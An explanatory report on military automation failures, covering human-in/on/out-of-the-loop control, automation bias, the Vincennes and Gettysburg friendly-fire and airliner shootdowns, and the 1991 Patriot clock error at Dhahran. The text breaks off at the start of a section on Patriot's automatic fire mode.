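# Military disasters involving automated systems, and how they compare with other catastrophic technology risks

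## What counts as a military automation disaster

Armed forces have automated parts of combat since the Second World War, when navies first fired torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship. Dozens of countries now protect their warships with guns that can fire on incoming missiles without a human order. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) cites a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed weapon systems able to attack targets with no operator involved. Automated systems have played a part in attacks on an airliner and on friendly jets, reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and spread destructive software far beyond its target.

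An automated system is a machine that senses, classifies, recommends or acts by rules or learned patterns, without a person doing that step. A military automation disaster is an event in which such a system, in military use, contributed to serious harm that its users did not intend. This definition excludes atrocities in which the system worked as intended, such as when a commander deliberately sends an accurate drone against civilians.

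### The steps of an engagement

Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that first went to sea in 1980, is a warship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. Stopping an attack takes five steps: detecting an object in the air, identifying it as a threat or as harmless, deciding whether to shoot, firing, and assessing whether the target is destroyed or needs another burst. Phalanx can perform all five automatically, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15*.

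Militaries automate all five because crews have little time to react. If a missile flies at 300 metres per second and comes into radar view ten kilometres away, the crew has about 33 seconds before it arrives.

Identifying aircraft is a likely source of trouble. Radar shows an aircraft's position, speed and height, but not who is on board. Crews therefore also use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. But a friendly jet with a faulty transponder, like an enemy aircraft, gives no valid answer, so a crew may mistake it for an enemy. Attacking one's own or allied forces by mistake is called friendly fire.

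Three phrases describe where people stand in this sequence. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, sets them out by what happens after the machine has done its task. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it carries on unless a person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can supervise it or step in while it works. For the ship's gun, the differences look like this:

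| Step | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar finds the object | Radar finds the object | Radar finds the object |
| Identify | Software proposes a label; an operator checks it | Software labels the object; an operator can correct the label | Software labels the object |
| Decide | The gun stays silent until an operator approves | The gun will fire unless an operator stops it | The program's rules settle the matter |
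| Fire | The gun aims and fires on the operator's command | The gun aims and fires; an operator can cut it off | The gun fires until its rules or its ammunition run out |
| Assess | The operator reviews the result and approves any further shot | The gun moves to the next target under supervision | The gun moves on; people learn the result later |

Operators of the systems in the middle column can't always intervene in time. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute at aircraft and missiles, and its magazine holds 1,550, so continuous fire would empty it in about 21 seconds. An operator who needed half a minute to notice a mistake would press the stop button too late. Scharre makes the same point about self-driving cars. An attentive driver in a slow car can use the steering wheel to take control, but it gives an inattentive passenger at motorway speed only the illusion of control. The important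 measure is the time between the start of a failure and the moment a person can correct it.

The hardware also doesn't determine which column applies. RTX's *Last line of defense*, the manufacturer's page on Phalanx, describes control stations on the newer model that let operators visually track and identify a target before the gun engages. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive described in 2023 a practice in which an operator makes the final call on each attack, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recounts. Whether a machine that could operate without a person in the loop has one can depend on training and on orders, which can change.

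American policy leaves room for both. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often cite a rule requiring a human in the loop, but no such rule exists. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". In April 2026 it approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future move towards systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, according to Bloomberg reporters who read the unpublished document (*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, NDTV). A Pentagon official told them that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true if the doctrine describes the future and the official was describing the present, so a claim about "the loop" needs to specify the date and the step it refers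 to.

### Autonomous weapons and decision support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human choice. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a homing missile is only semi-autonomous if an operator picked the target or a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank does not count as a specific group, so a drone ordered to find and destroy any tank of a given model is choosing its own targets by the directive's definition, even though a person wrote the description.

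This definition counts weapons with a human on the loop as autonomous, so it includes Phalanx in its automatic mode. Other governments and campaign groups define the term differently, and Just Security notes that it has no settled meaning.

A machine can be autonomous in this sense without being sophisticated. Scharre distinguishes the degree of human control from the complexity of the machine. A toaster, for example, runs without supervision but is not intelligent. Complexity still matters, because operators can learn how a simple machine fails, but they may predict a complex machine's behaviour correctly in ordinary conditions without knowing the limits of those conditions.

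A decision support system is software that gathers information and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve, but does not fire weapons itself. It may sort through satellite images and intercepted messages, mark a building as a probable command post and rank it on a list. Officers then decide whether to strike, and a crew launches any weapon. In October 2026 the U.S. Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and help with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects in development.

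Debate about "killer robots" tends to overlook software that helps produce target lists, although a wrong entry on a list can kill as many people as an error by an automated gun. Some rules omit such software too. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems does not apply to autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, or to autonomous capabilities in cyberspace.

### Automation bias

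Human approval protects against a machine's error only if the person checks the machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output. The warship's crew would make an error of omission if it ignored a lookout's report of a smoke trail because the radar screen was empty. It would make an error of commission if it fired at an airliner because the screen labeled it hostile, even though height readings showed the aircraft climbing away.

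People can keep trusting a machine's output despite strong evidence that it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, where faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Those who relied on the software found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

Individual carelessness explains only some of this bias. Kahn and colleagues trace it to the display's design and the organisation's training and procedures as well. They also discuss the opposite failure, in which people come to harm because they distrust automation that is right.

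Automation bias is easy to overuse as an explanation after the fact. An officer who has half a minute and a single screen may be acting as sensibly as anyone could by trusting it. An investigator should call the error automation bias only if there is evidence that the officer had contrary information, or could have obtained it in the time available, and did not use it.

### Three levels of harm

This report classifies events roughly by the number of deaths. An incident kills fewer than ten people, and often nobody, while a disaster kills between ten and ten thousand. A global catastrophe causes harm on a world scale, though proposed thresholds vary. Maas and colleagues set theirs at one million deaths, occurring within minutes to several years and across several world regions. Under an older, influential definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in economic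 losses would clearly qualify, while 10,000 deaths probably would not. The one-million threshold is more useful for military cases because a regional war could exceed it without coming near 10 million deaths.

Every documented case of military automation failure falls in the first two levels. The 2026 strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed an estimated 120 children according to NDTV, belongs in the second, regardless of how much of it is attributed to automation. There are no documented cases in the range from ten thousand to one million deaths or above it, so claims about the top of the scale rely on scenarios and comparisons with other technologies.

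Ranking events by deaths misplaces some of them. A cyber weapon can cost companies billions of dollars without causing any traceable deaths, so its economic damage must be listed alongside its place on the scale. Near misses, which are failures that could have caused a disaster but were stopped or ended by luck, are even harder to place. Scharre describes one from the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific. As eight of the jets crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

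A false alarm, meaning a warning of an attack that is not happening, counts as a near miss when the people who receive it can strike back. By death toll it ranks as an incident, but it may be stronger evidence of what could happen than a disaster that killed a hundred people, because one more decision could have led to a deadlier strike.

### Two routes to harm

A machine's error can do harm directly, as when a weapon hits the wrong target. The harm is then limited by what the weapon can do. Scharre calls the amount of harm possible before anyone can intervene its damage potential, which grows with the power and quantity of its ammunition, its speed, its reach and the delay before a person can correct it. A gun with 21 seconds of ammunition can do terrible damage to one aircraft but cannot destroy a city. A flaw in shared software may affect hundreds of weapons at once, so the number in use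 matters as well as the power of each. Even so, Maas and colleagues judged in 2023 that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to kill a million people in the near future, given what it would take to build and deliver enough of them.

Harm can also come through escalation, an intended or unintended increase in the scale or violence of a conflict. Suppose the warship's defences mistakenly shoot down a neighbouring country's patrol aircraft during a period of tension. The neighbour cannot tell whether the attack was deliberate. It fires on the ship, the ship's government fires back, and both sides put their forces on higher alert, which leaves them less time to examine the next radar contact. A false alarm can start a similar sequence without any weapon having been fired, if leaders act on the warning. The most extreme outcome is accidental war, which is a war, or a large expansion of one,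 that no government chose and that began with an error or with machines reacting to each other.

When an incident escalates, the potential damage depends on the arsenals of the countries involved and hardly at all on the first weapon used. For nuclear powers, those arsenals set no practical limit. Maas and colleagues see a much higher potential for global catastrophe where military AI meets nuclear weapons than in autonomous weapons by themselves. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence* names the use of AI in nuclear command and control as the most serious long-term risk, and warns that a failed or hacked decision support system could cause accidental escalation. These arguments describe how escalation could happen, but the foundation gives no case in which it has. Escalation also requires several further decisions, most of which people still make, and each gives someone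 a chance to stop it.

### What the machine contributed

Automation is rarely the only cause of these disasters. The Pentagon's definition of a weapon system "failure" includes human error, software errors, poor interaction between operator and machine, lost communications, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations. This definition suits engineers trying to prevent accidents by any available means, but it is less useful for judging how dangerous automation is, because it counts a gunner's mistake and a coding error alike. Some researchers go further and call accidents with such mixed causes "normal accidents", which they expect in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and quickly affect one another.

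Assessing each case therefore means asking what the machine did, what people did, and what would probably have happened without the machine. Scharre describes a civilian accident that illustrates this. In June 2009 Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic when its airspeed sensors froze. The autopilot disengaged and returned control to the pilots, who recognised within eleven seconds that they had lost the airspeed readings. The aircraft was flying normally, but the pilots then misread what it was doing and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The automation disengaged at a difficult moment and its state was hard to understand, but the crew made the fatal control inputs.

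The answer to the third question in this case depends on whether the alternative is no automation at all or the same automation with a clearer display and better training. Scharre thinks the confusion would probably not have arisen on a simpler aircraft. He also notes that autopilots have made flying safer overall, so a world without them would have had other crashes.

In military cases, a wrong target does not by itself show that the automation was at fault, because soldiers without any automation also shoot at their own side and at civilians. Investigators have to ask whether an unaided crew with the same radar picture and the same few minutes would have done better, and whether an incoming missile would have sunk the ship while they tried. They can often establish the first two answers from recordings and testimony, but the third is always a judgement about something that did not happen,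 so it deserves less confidence.

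## Two Aegis cruisers that fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988 and 2024

Aegis is the combat system that connects the radar, computers, displays and missiles of the U.S. Navy's cruisers and destroyers. In 1988 the crew of one Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In 2024 the crew of another, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American jet and nearly hit a second. Vincennes's computers recorded what the radar detected, second by second, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew believed.

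### What Aegis does

The system's SPY-1 radar measures an aircraft's position, height, course and speed. Software joins successive detections into a track and gives it a number. Operators in the ship's control room use that number when they discuss the aircraft over their headsets. Ships also send tracks to each other over a radio data link. Two ships may detect the same aircraft and number it differently, so the software has to match the two tracks and drop one of the numbers.

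Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft its operators were tracking. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that people still had to make that judgement.

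IFF can positively identify only friendly military aircraft. Mode IV uses encryption, so a correct reply shows that an aircraft is friendly. Mode II is for military aircraft. Airliners and military aircraft can both reply in Mode III, with a four-digit code that air traffic controllers assign. No IFF reply proves that an aircraft is an airliner, because an attacker can send a Mode III code too.

In 1988 the captain and his senior officers watched four large screens that showed a map with a symbol for each track. The screens could not show altitude as it changed. An operator had to select an aircraft's track and read its altitude on a small panel at his own console. A separate box displayed identification friend or foe (IFF) replies, but it did not always link a reply to a track.

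Crews choose how much Aegis does by itself. In its most automatic mode, with a human on the loop, it can launch missiles at tracks that meet criteria the crew entered in advance. Vincennes did not fire that way. On the day of the shootdown, its software was sending IFF queries once a minute. It would also have labelled an unidentified aircraft an assumed enemy if it was flying above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, a combination no Airbus can reach. One of the ship's Phalanx guns was in automatic mode with a "hold fire" setting on. There was a human in the loop throughout, because people labelled the airliner, ordered the attack and turned the firing key.

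### Seven minutes on board Vincennes

In the summer of 1988, the U.S. Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War. An Iraqi aircraft had attacked an American warship, USS Stark, by mistake the year before, and commanders had since told captains they did not have to wait to be fired on. Standing orders required crews to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Bandar Abbas, an Iranian airport near the Strait of Hormuz, served both airliners and fighters. At least one Iranian F-14 had moved there on 25 June, and intelligence reports warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

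On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, closed on the boats at high speed and opened fire at 06:43 GMT. Four minutes later Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late, and climbed along its usual air corridor towards the fight. The control tower had not warned the airliner's pilots about the battle.

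The investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed what followed from the ship's data tapes and logs and from testimony. Distances here are in nautical miles from Vincennes.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy", as orders require |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable; the track's number changes from 4474 to 4131 |
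| 06:49 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first warning, on a military frequency |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; an operator tags the track "F-14" on the large screen |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that the aircraft may be an airliner |
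| 06:52 | 22 miles, 9,200 feet | The captain lets the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark without firing |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | Inside 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

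Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed at 06:50, and the officer directing the surface fight ordered a 30-knot turn so sharp that books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room.

Rogers also took the airliner's silence as a sign of hostility. The ship sent some of its warnings on a military distress frequency that commercial aircraft do not answer. It repeated them on the civilian distress frequency, but did not make clear which aircraft it was addressing. The investigators thought the pilots were probably not listening to that frequency because they were busy with the climb and with two air traffic control centres.

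### The code, the number and the descent

The crew identified an unknown aircraft as an F-14 after the identification supervisor saw and reported a military code, Mode II 1100, which naval intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Flight 655 never sent that code. Airbus had never delivered an airliner with Mode II equipment, and the main Aegis computers recorded only the airliner's civilian code, 6760, from take-off to impact.

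The investigators traced the false reading to the separate IFF box. The supervisor had selected the airliner's track as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the box accepted replies stayed over Bandar Abbas, because an operator had to move it by hand. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the sea surface. A military aircraft parked at the airport could therefore have answered, and the box would have shown its reply as if it came from the airliner.

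This is the clearest case of the equipment misleading the crew. The reply was probably genuine, but the box did not make it obvious to the operator that it came from somewhere else. He could still have caught the mistake, since the code appeared only once and his own console held contrary data. This fits the test for automation bias, because he had the evidence in front of him and did not use it, although he had very little time.

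The change of track number created another opportunity for error. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474. A frigate about 18 miles away, USS Sides, had numbered it 4131, and the software correctly merged the two tracks and kept the frigate's number. About three minutes later a British destroyer, HMS Manchester, joined the data link and used 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. An operator who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could now enter that number and read the speed and height of a different aircraft.

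One operator on Vincennes did call up the airliner's old track number, 4474, for five seconds at 06:52. The number had been reassigned by then, and the panel would have shown an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was doing roughly 360. The identification supervisor later remembered a speed of 445 knots, and the ship reported the same figure after the attack. The match is suggestive, but he also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the distant aircraft was above 11,000. Fogarty's team found that no other aircraft had shared the airliner's new number, 4131, but someone could still have read the old number by mistake. The reused number may therefore explain the false speed, but it does not explain the reported descent.

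Until the airliner was about 15 miles away, the captain heard correct ranges and altitudes. Then the tactical information coordinator, an enlisted man who kept the senior officers informed over the headset circuit, began to report that the aircraft was descending, although the altitude figures on his own console were rising throughout. He repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. Three others supported him, though they may not have reached that conclusion independently.

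An officer beside the captain was responsible for watching for air threats, but he passed the reports on without looking at the panel in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything", because he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

Fogarty's team suggested that the coordinator may have read out only the range, which really was falling, and his listeners may have mistaken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two figures himself. The team also traced one man's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner, which passed through that height about 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

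### Stress, screens and the captain

A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist advised the investigation after its hearings had closed. They thought stress and fixation on the task may have led the coordinator to distort the data unconsciously, rejecting figures that did not fit his belief that an F-14 was attacking. They called this pattern "scenario fulfillment". It would explain why he mistakenly saw a descent rather than making some other error. But the theory is hard to test, because almost any mistake that matched the crew's expectations would have supported it equally well.

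The organisation of the control room also contributed. Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to his side to handle the wider tactical picture, which left the ship's own air-defence desk to a less experienced officer. The coordinator regarded this officer as weak and began to take the lead himself. General George Crist, head of U.S. Central Command, concluded that this arrangement had removed a second check on what the captain heard.

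Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent towards the ship "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. He also thought the IFF error was not critical, because without it the crew would still have faced an assumed enemy aircraft that was closing on the ship and ignoring warnings.

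Crowe is right about the label, but his argument is too hasty about the decision to fire. Rogers had already let the aircraft come within 20 miles without firing because the ship had detected no radar signals from it, so he was still weighing evidence. A correct report that it was climbing would have given him another reason to wait, though nobody can know whether he would have. Fogarty's team came closer to this view, writing that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his Aegis computers.

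The crew ignored a correct automated altitude reading, which makes it awkward to describe the case as excessive trust in a machine. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the investigation blamed the sailors, not the equipment. The same article noted that the findings contradicted key parts of Crowe's first public account, that Aegis had tracked an aircraft descending at 7,500 feet and 520 miles an hour. On the day of the attack, President Reagan had called it "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988).

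But human error and machine design are hard to separate here, because the display made a vital fact hard to see. An officer looking at the large screen saw the airliner approaching with an "F-14" tag beside it, but not whether it was climbing. After visiting a mock-up of the control room with Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci, Crowe himself asked the Navy to consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen, and to put vital data there so that officers would not have to look back and forth between displays.

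Some of the crew also coped badly with their consoles under pressure. The tapes show the operator who supervised the missiles pressing a request button more than 20 times while the air-defence officer failed to complete the steps to authorise the request. That officer repeatedly pressed "engage" before he had chosen a weapon. These errors did not cause the attack and may have delayed it slightly.

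Others criticised the Navy's training and its choice of ship. A former Aegis cruiser captain said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* that preparing for war with the Soviet Union had not equipped sailors for a place where possible attackers mingled with civilian traffic. Senator Robert Byrd, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*, complained that the Navy was using a billion-dollar cruiser to chase speedboats in what amounted to a lake. Crowe answered that an Aegis cruiser offered the best defence against Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles. That justifies sending the ship to the Gulf, but not using it against small boats under an airliner's route.

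Captain Rogers's decision to take Vincennes into Iranian territorial waters during the gun battle is also open to question. The rules allowed this only in pursuit of an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Rogers testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats turned towards his ships, and Fogarty's team accepted that he had applied the rules correctly.

The best evidence of what another crew could do comes from the frigate Sides, which had no Aegis system. Its operators saw the same aircraft climbing and read a civilian code, and some identified it as a regular commercial flight. Its captain, David Carlson, judged that it was no threat to his ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, he later reflected that the track had not behaved like a combat aircraft. The comparison is imperfect, since Sides was not in the gun battle and the airliner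 was not heading for it. Still, in those few minutes, a crew with simpler equipment had the information needed to doubt the F-14 label.

Fogarty's team found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy, and held that Iran shared responsibility because it had let an airliner fly over a battle. When Crowe and Carlucci presented the findings, the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that one officer was criticized for failing to verify what he told the captain. In his covering memorandum, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Carlucci directed Crist to withdraw an administrative censure.

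Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, but did not accept legal liability.

### Gettysburg and its own jets

Gettysburg belonged to the same class of cruiser as Vincennes. In December 2024 it was responsible for the air defence of the USS Harry S. Truman's aircraft carrier group in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces from Yemen had been attacking ships with drones and missiles. On 21 December the carrier's jets struck targets in Yemen, and the Houthis fired back sooner than Gettysburg's crew expected. The group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, an American official told The War Zone (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*).

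The cruiser had rejoined the carrier only three days earlier. It had operated with the group on seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the strike on Yemen, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which draws on the Navy investigation released in December 2025. During the night, commanders reassigned some of the returning jets to hunt incoming drones. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, was so surprised that he called his superiors.

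Gettysburg should have had two electronic ways to recognise these aircraft: Link 16, a data link through which ships and jets exchange their positions and identities, and a separate check called IFF (identification friend or foe). Both had been failing for weeks. On the night of the incident, Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. GMT, Air Force Times reports. Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, described outdated IFF symbols and replies that did not match the group's shared radar picture. Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command.

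The crew had also reduced the cruiser's radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the attack. The E-2D radar aircraft overhead, which should have given the group a wider view, had trouble with its own radar.

The watchstanders didn't know that their IFF was not working, and observers on the cruiser wrongly believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. An aircraft that approached the carrier without an apparent friendly reply therefore looked like a Houthi missile.

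At 11:25 p.m. GMT on 21 December, when it was already 22 December in the Red Sea, Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was coming in to land after refuelling other jets. The pilot saw the missile rise and thought it was meant for a drone until it turned towards him. He and his weapons officer ejected before it hit, and rescuers recovered both from the sea without serious injuries.

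Within about a minute, the cruiser fired at a second Super Hornet, whose crew had just watched the first explosion. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept one hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet, close enough to shake it, before falling into the sea. Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire on it. The Navy's first account mentioned only one jet. The Maritime Executive's *Report USS Gettysburg Nearly Shot Down a Second Friendly Fighter Jet* relayed a source's correction that the cruiser had fired on two.

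According to Air Force Times, the carrier group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice the mistake, seeing symbols for friendly aircraft where the crew had reported a cruise missile. A voice on the radio then said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. An immediate order would have come too late for the first jet, and possibly for the second, because the cruiser fired on it so soon afterwards. Without an order from the staff, only the cruiser's own decision not to fire protected the third jet.

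### The Navy's verdict on Gettysburg

The Navy's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup means that subordinates keep speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention the IFF and Link 16 faults.

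The investigators cited both deficient equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency, and found that Hodges could have understood and reduced both problems. They judged that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticised people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on information from the ship's technology. The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the accumulated risk.

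Gettysburg's equipment misled its crew more directly than Aegis misled the crew of Vincennes. The main computers on Vincennes held the right code and altitude, but people overrode or overlooked them. On Gettysburg, the IFF equipment failed to mark friendly jets as friendly, and the operators did not know it had failed. Calling their error automation bias is fair for the ship and the group as a whole, because people in both had seen weeks of faults, but it is less fair to a watchstander whom nobody had told about them.

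A working IFF system would probably have prevented the attack by identifying the jets as friendly. Doing without automation is much less attractive, because Houthi missiles really were heading for the ships that night, and a crew without radar tracking and computer-guided missiles would have had little chance of stopping them.

### Thirty-six years of corrections

By 2024, the Navy had better tools for recognising its own aircraft. Vincennes had no electronic means of proving that an airliner was harmless, whereas Gettysburg's jets could transmit their identity over both IFF and Link 16. But an unnoticed fault in those signals becomes more dangerous as crews rely on them more.

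In 2024 the Navy still did not reliably follow Crowe's 1988 advice on handling doubtful information. He had written that a senior officer should confirm important reports, especially those that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire. On Vincennes, one officer had stood up and said that the aircraft might be an airliner. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement went on. In the 2024 case, investigators found that the crew had failed to challenge its captain, and that the group staff had seen the friendly symbols but had not acted on them in time.

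The Navy's account of its technology did change. In 1988 Crowe said Aegis had performed as designed, and he treated better displays as a refinement. The War Zone reports that after the Gettysburg shootdown, senior officers told reporters the IFF software fault affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers. They said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident and had started 15 training initiatives. By then, more than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the fighting. In December 2025 the officers said the software repairs were still under way.

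## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The U.S. Army's Patriot does on land much of what Aegis does at sea. A radar tracks objects in the air, software classifies them, and guided missiles shoot down the ones marked as hostile. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi missile that went on to kill 28 American soldiers. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired on two allied jets and killed three airmen.

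A battery has one ground radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers. About six batteries make up a battalion, and a command post called the Information Coordination Center directs them.

### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud, a crude ballistic missile, hit a U.S. Army barracks near Dhahran. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no Patriot was launched to stop it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, explains why no Patriot was launched.

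Engineers designed Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. They expected crews to run it for a few hours and then move. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in place for long periods and faced Scuds flying at about 3,750 miles per hour.

When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the software predicts where the object should be when the radar next looks. It then processes only the echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the software confirms it as a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software discards the missile's echo because it falls outside the gate.

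The prediction depends on the missile's velocity and on the time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after an hour it stood at 36,000. The computer converted this count to seconds, in effect multiplying it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer, a 1970s design, had registers only 24 bits long and cut off the remaining digits, so each tick came out about 0.000000095 seconds short.

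Over 100 hours the loss adds up as follows:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks
- 3,600,000 ticks × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO's table lists a clock error of 0.3433 seconds after 100 hours of running, and a resulting range gate shift of 687 metres. At 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,676 metres per second), the shift would be only about 575 metres. Every row of the table fits a speed of roughly 2,000 metres per second, so GAO seems to have used that round figure, although it does not explain the choice.

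| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The choice of speed does not change the diagnosis. Patriot lost a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had run for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted five times that far at either speed.

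This account does not explain why the clock error mattered. A clock that is a third of a second slow should do little harm if every calculation uses it, because the error cancels when the computer subtracts one time from another. The software must have compared a time that contained the error with one that contained less of it or none. The GAO report does not identify where in the program this happened.

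The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February its Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. The Israelis had attached data recorders to their batteries, but American commanders had declined to do so because they feared shutting the system down. Army officials thought the Israeli case was unusual because they assumed that other crews did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli figures to calculate when the system would stop tracking Scuds, which by simple proportion was after 20 hours.

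On 21 February the office told crews that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long. The battery at Dhahran must have begun its final run at about the time of this message. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so doing it every few hours would have kept the error harmless. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack, because the Army needed time to arrange air and ground transport.

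The machine's part in this failure is unusually clear because its arithmetic was wrong and no operator caused the error. The crew did not show automation bias either, because nobody had given them a figure that would have given them reason to distrust the system. A working clock would have given the battery a chance to fire, but it might not have saved the soldiers. After the war, scientists disputed how many Scuds Patriot had stopped.

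### How automatic fire became normal

Patriot can engage targets with a human in the loop (semi-automatic mode) or only on the loop, able to veto a shot (automatic mode).

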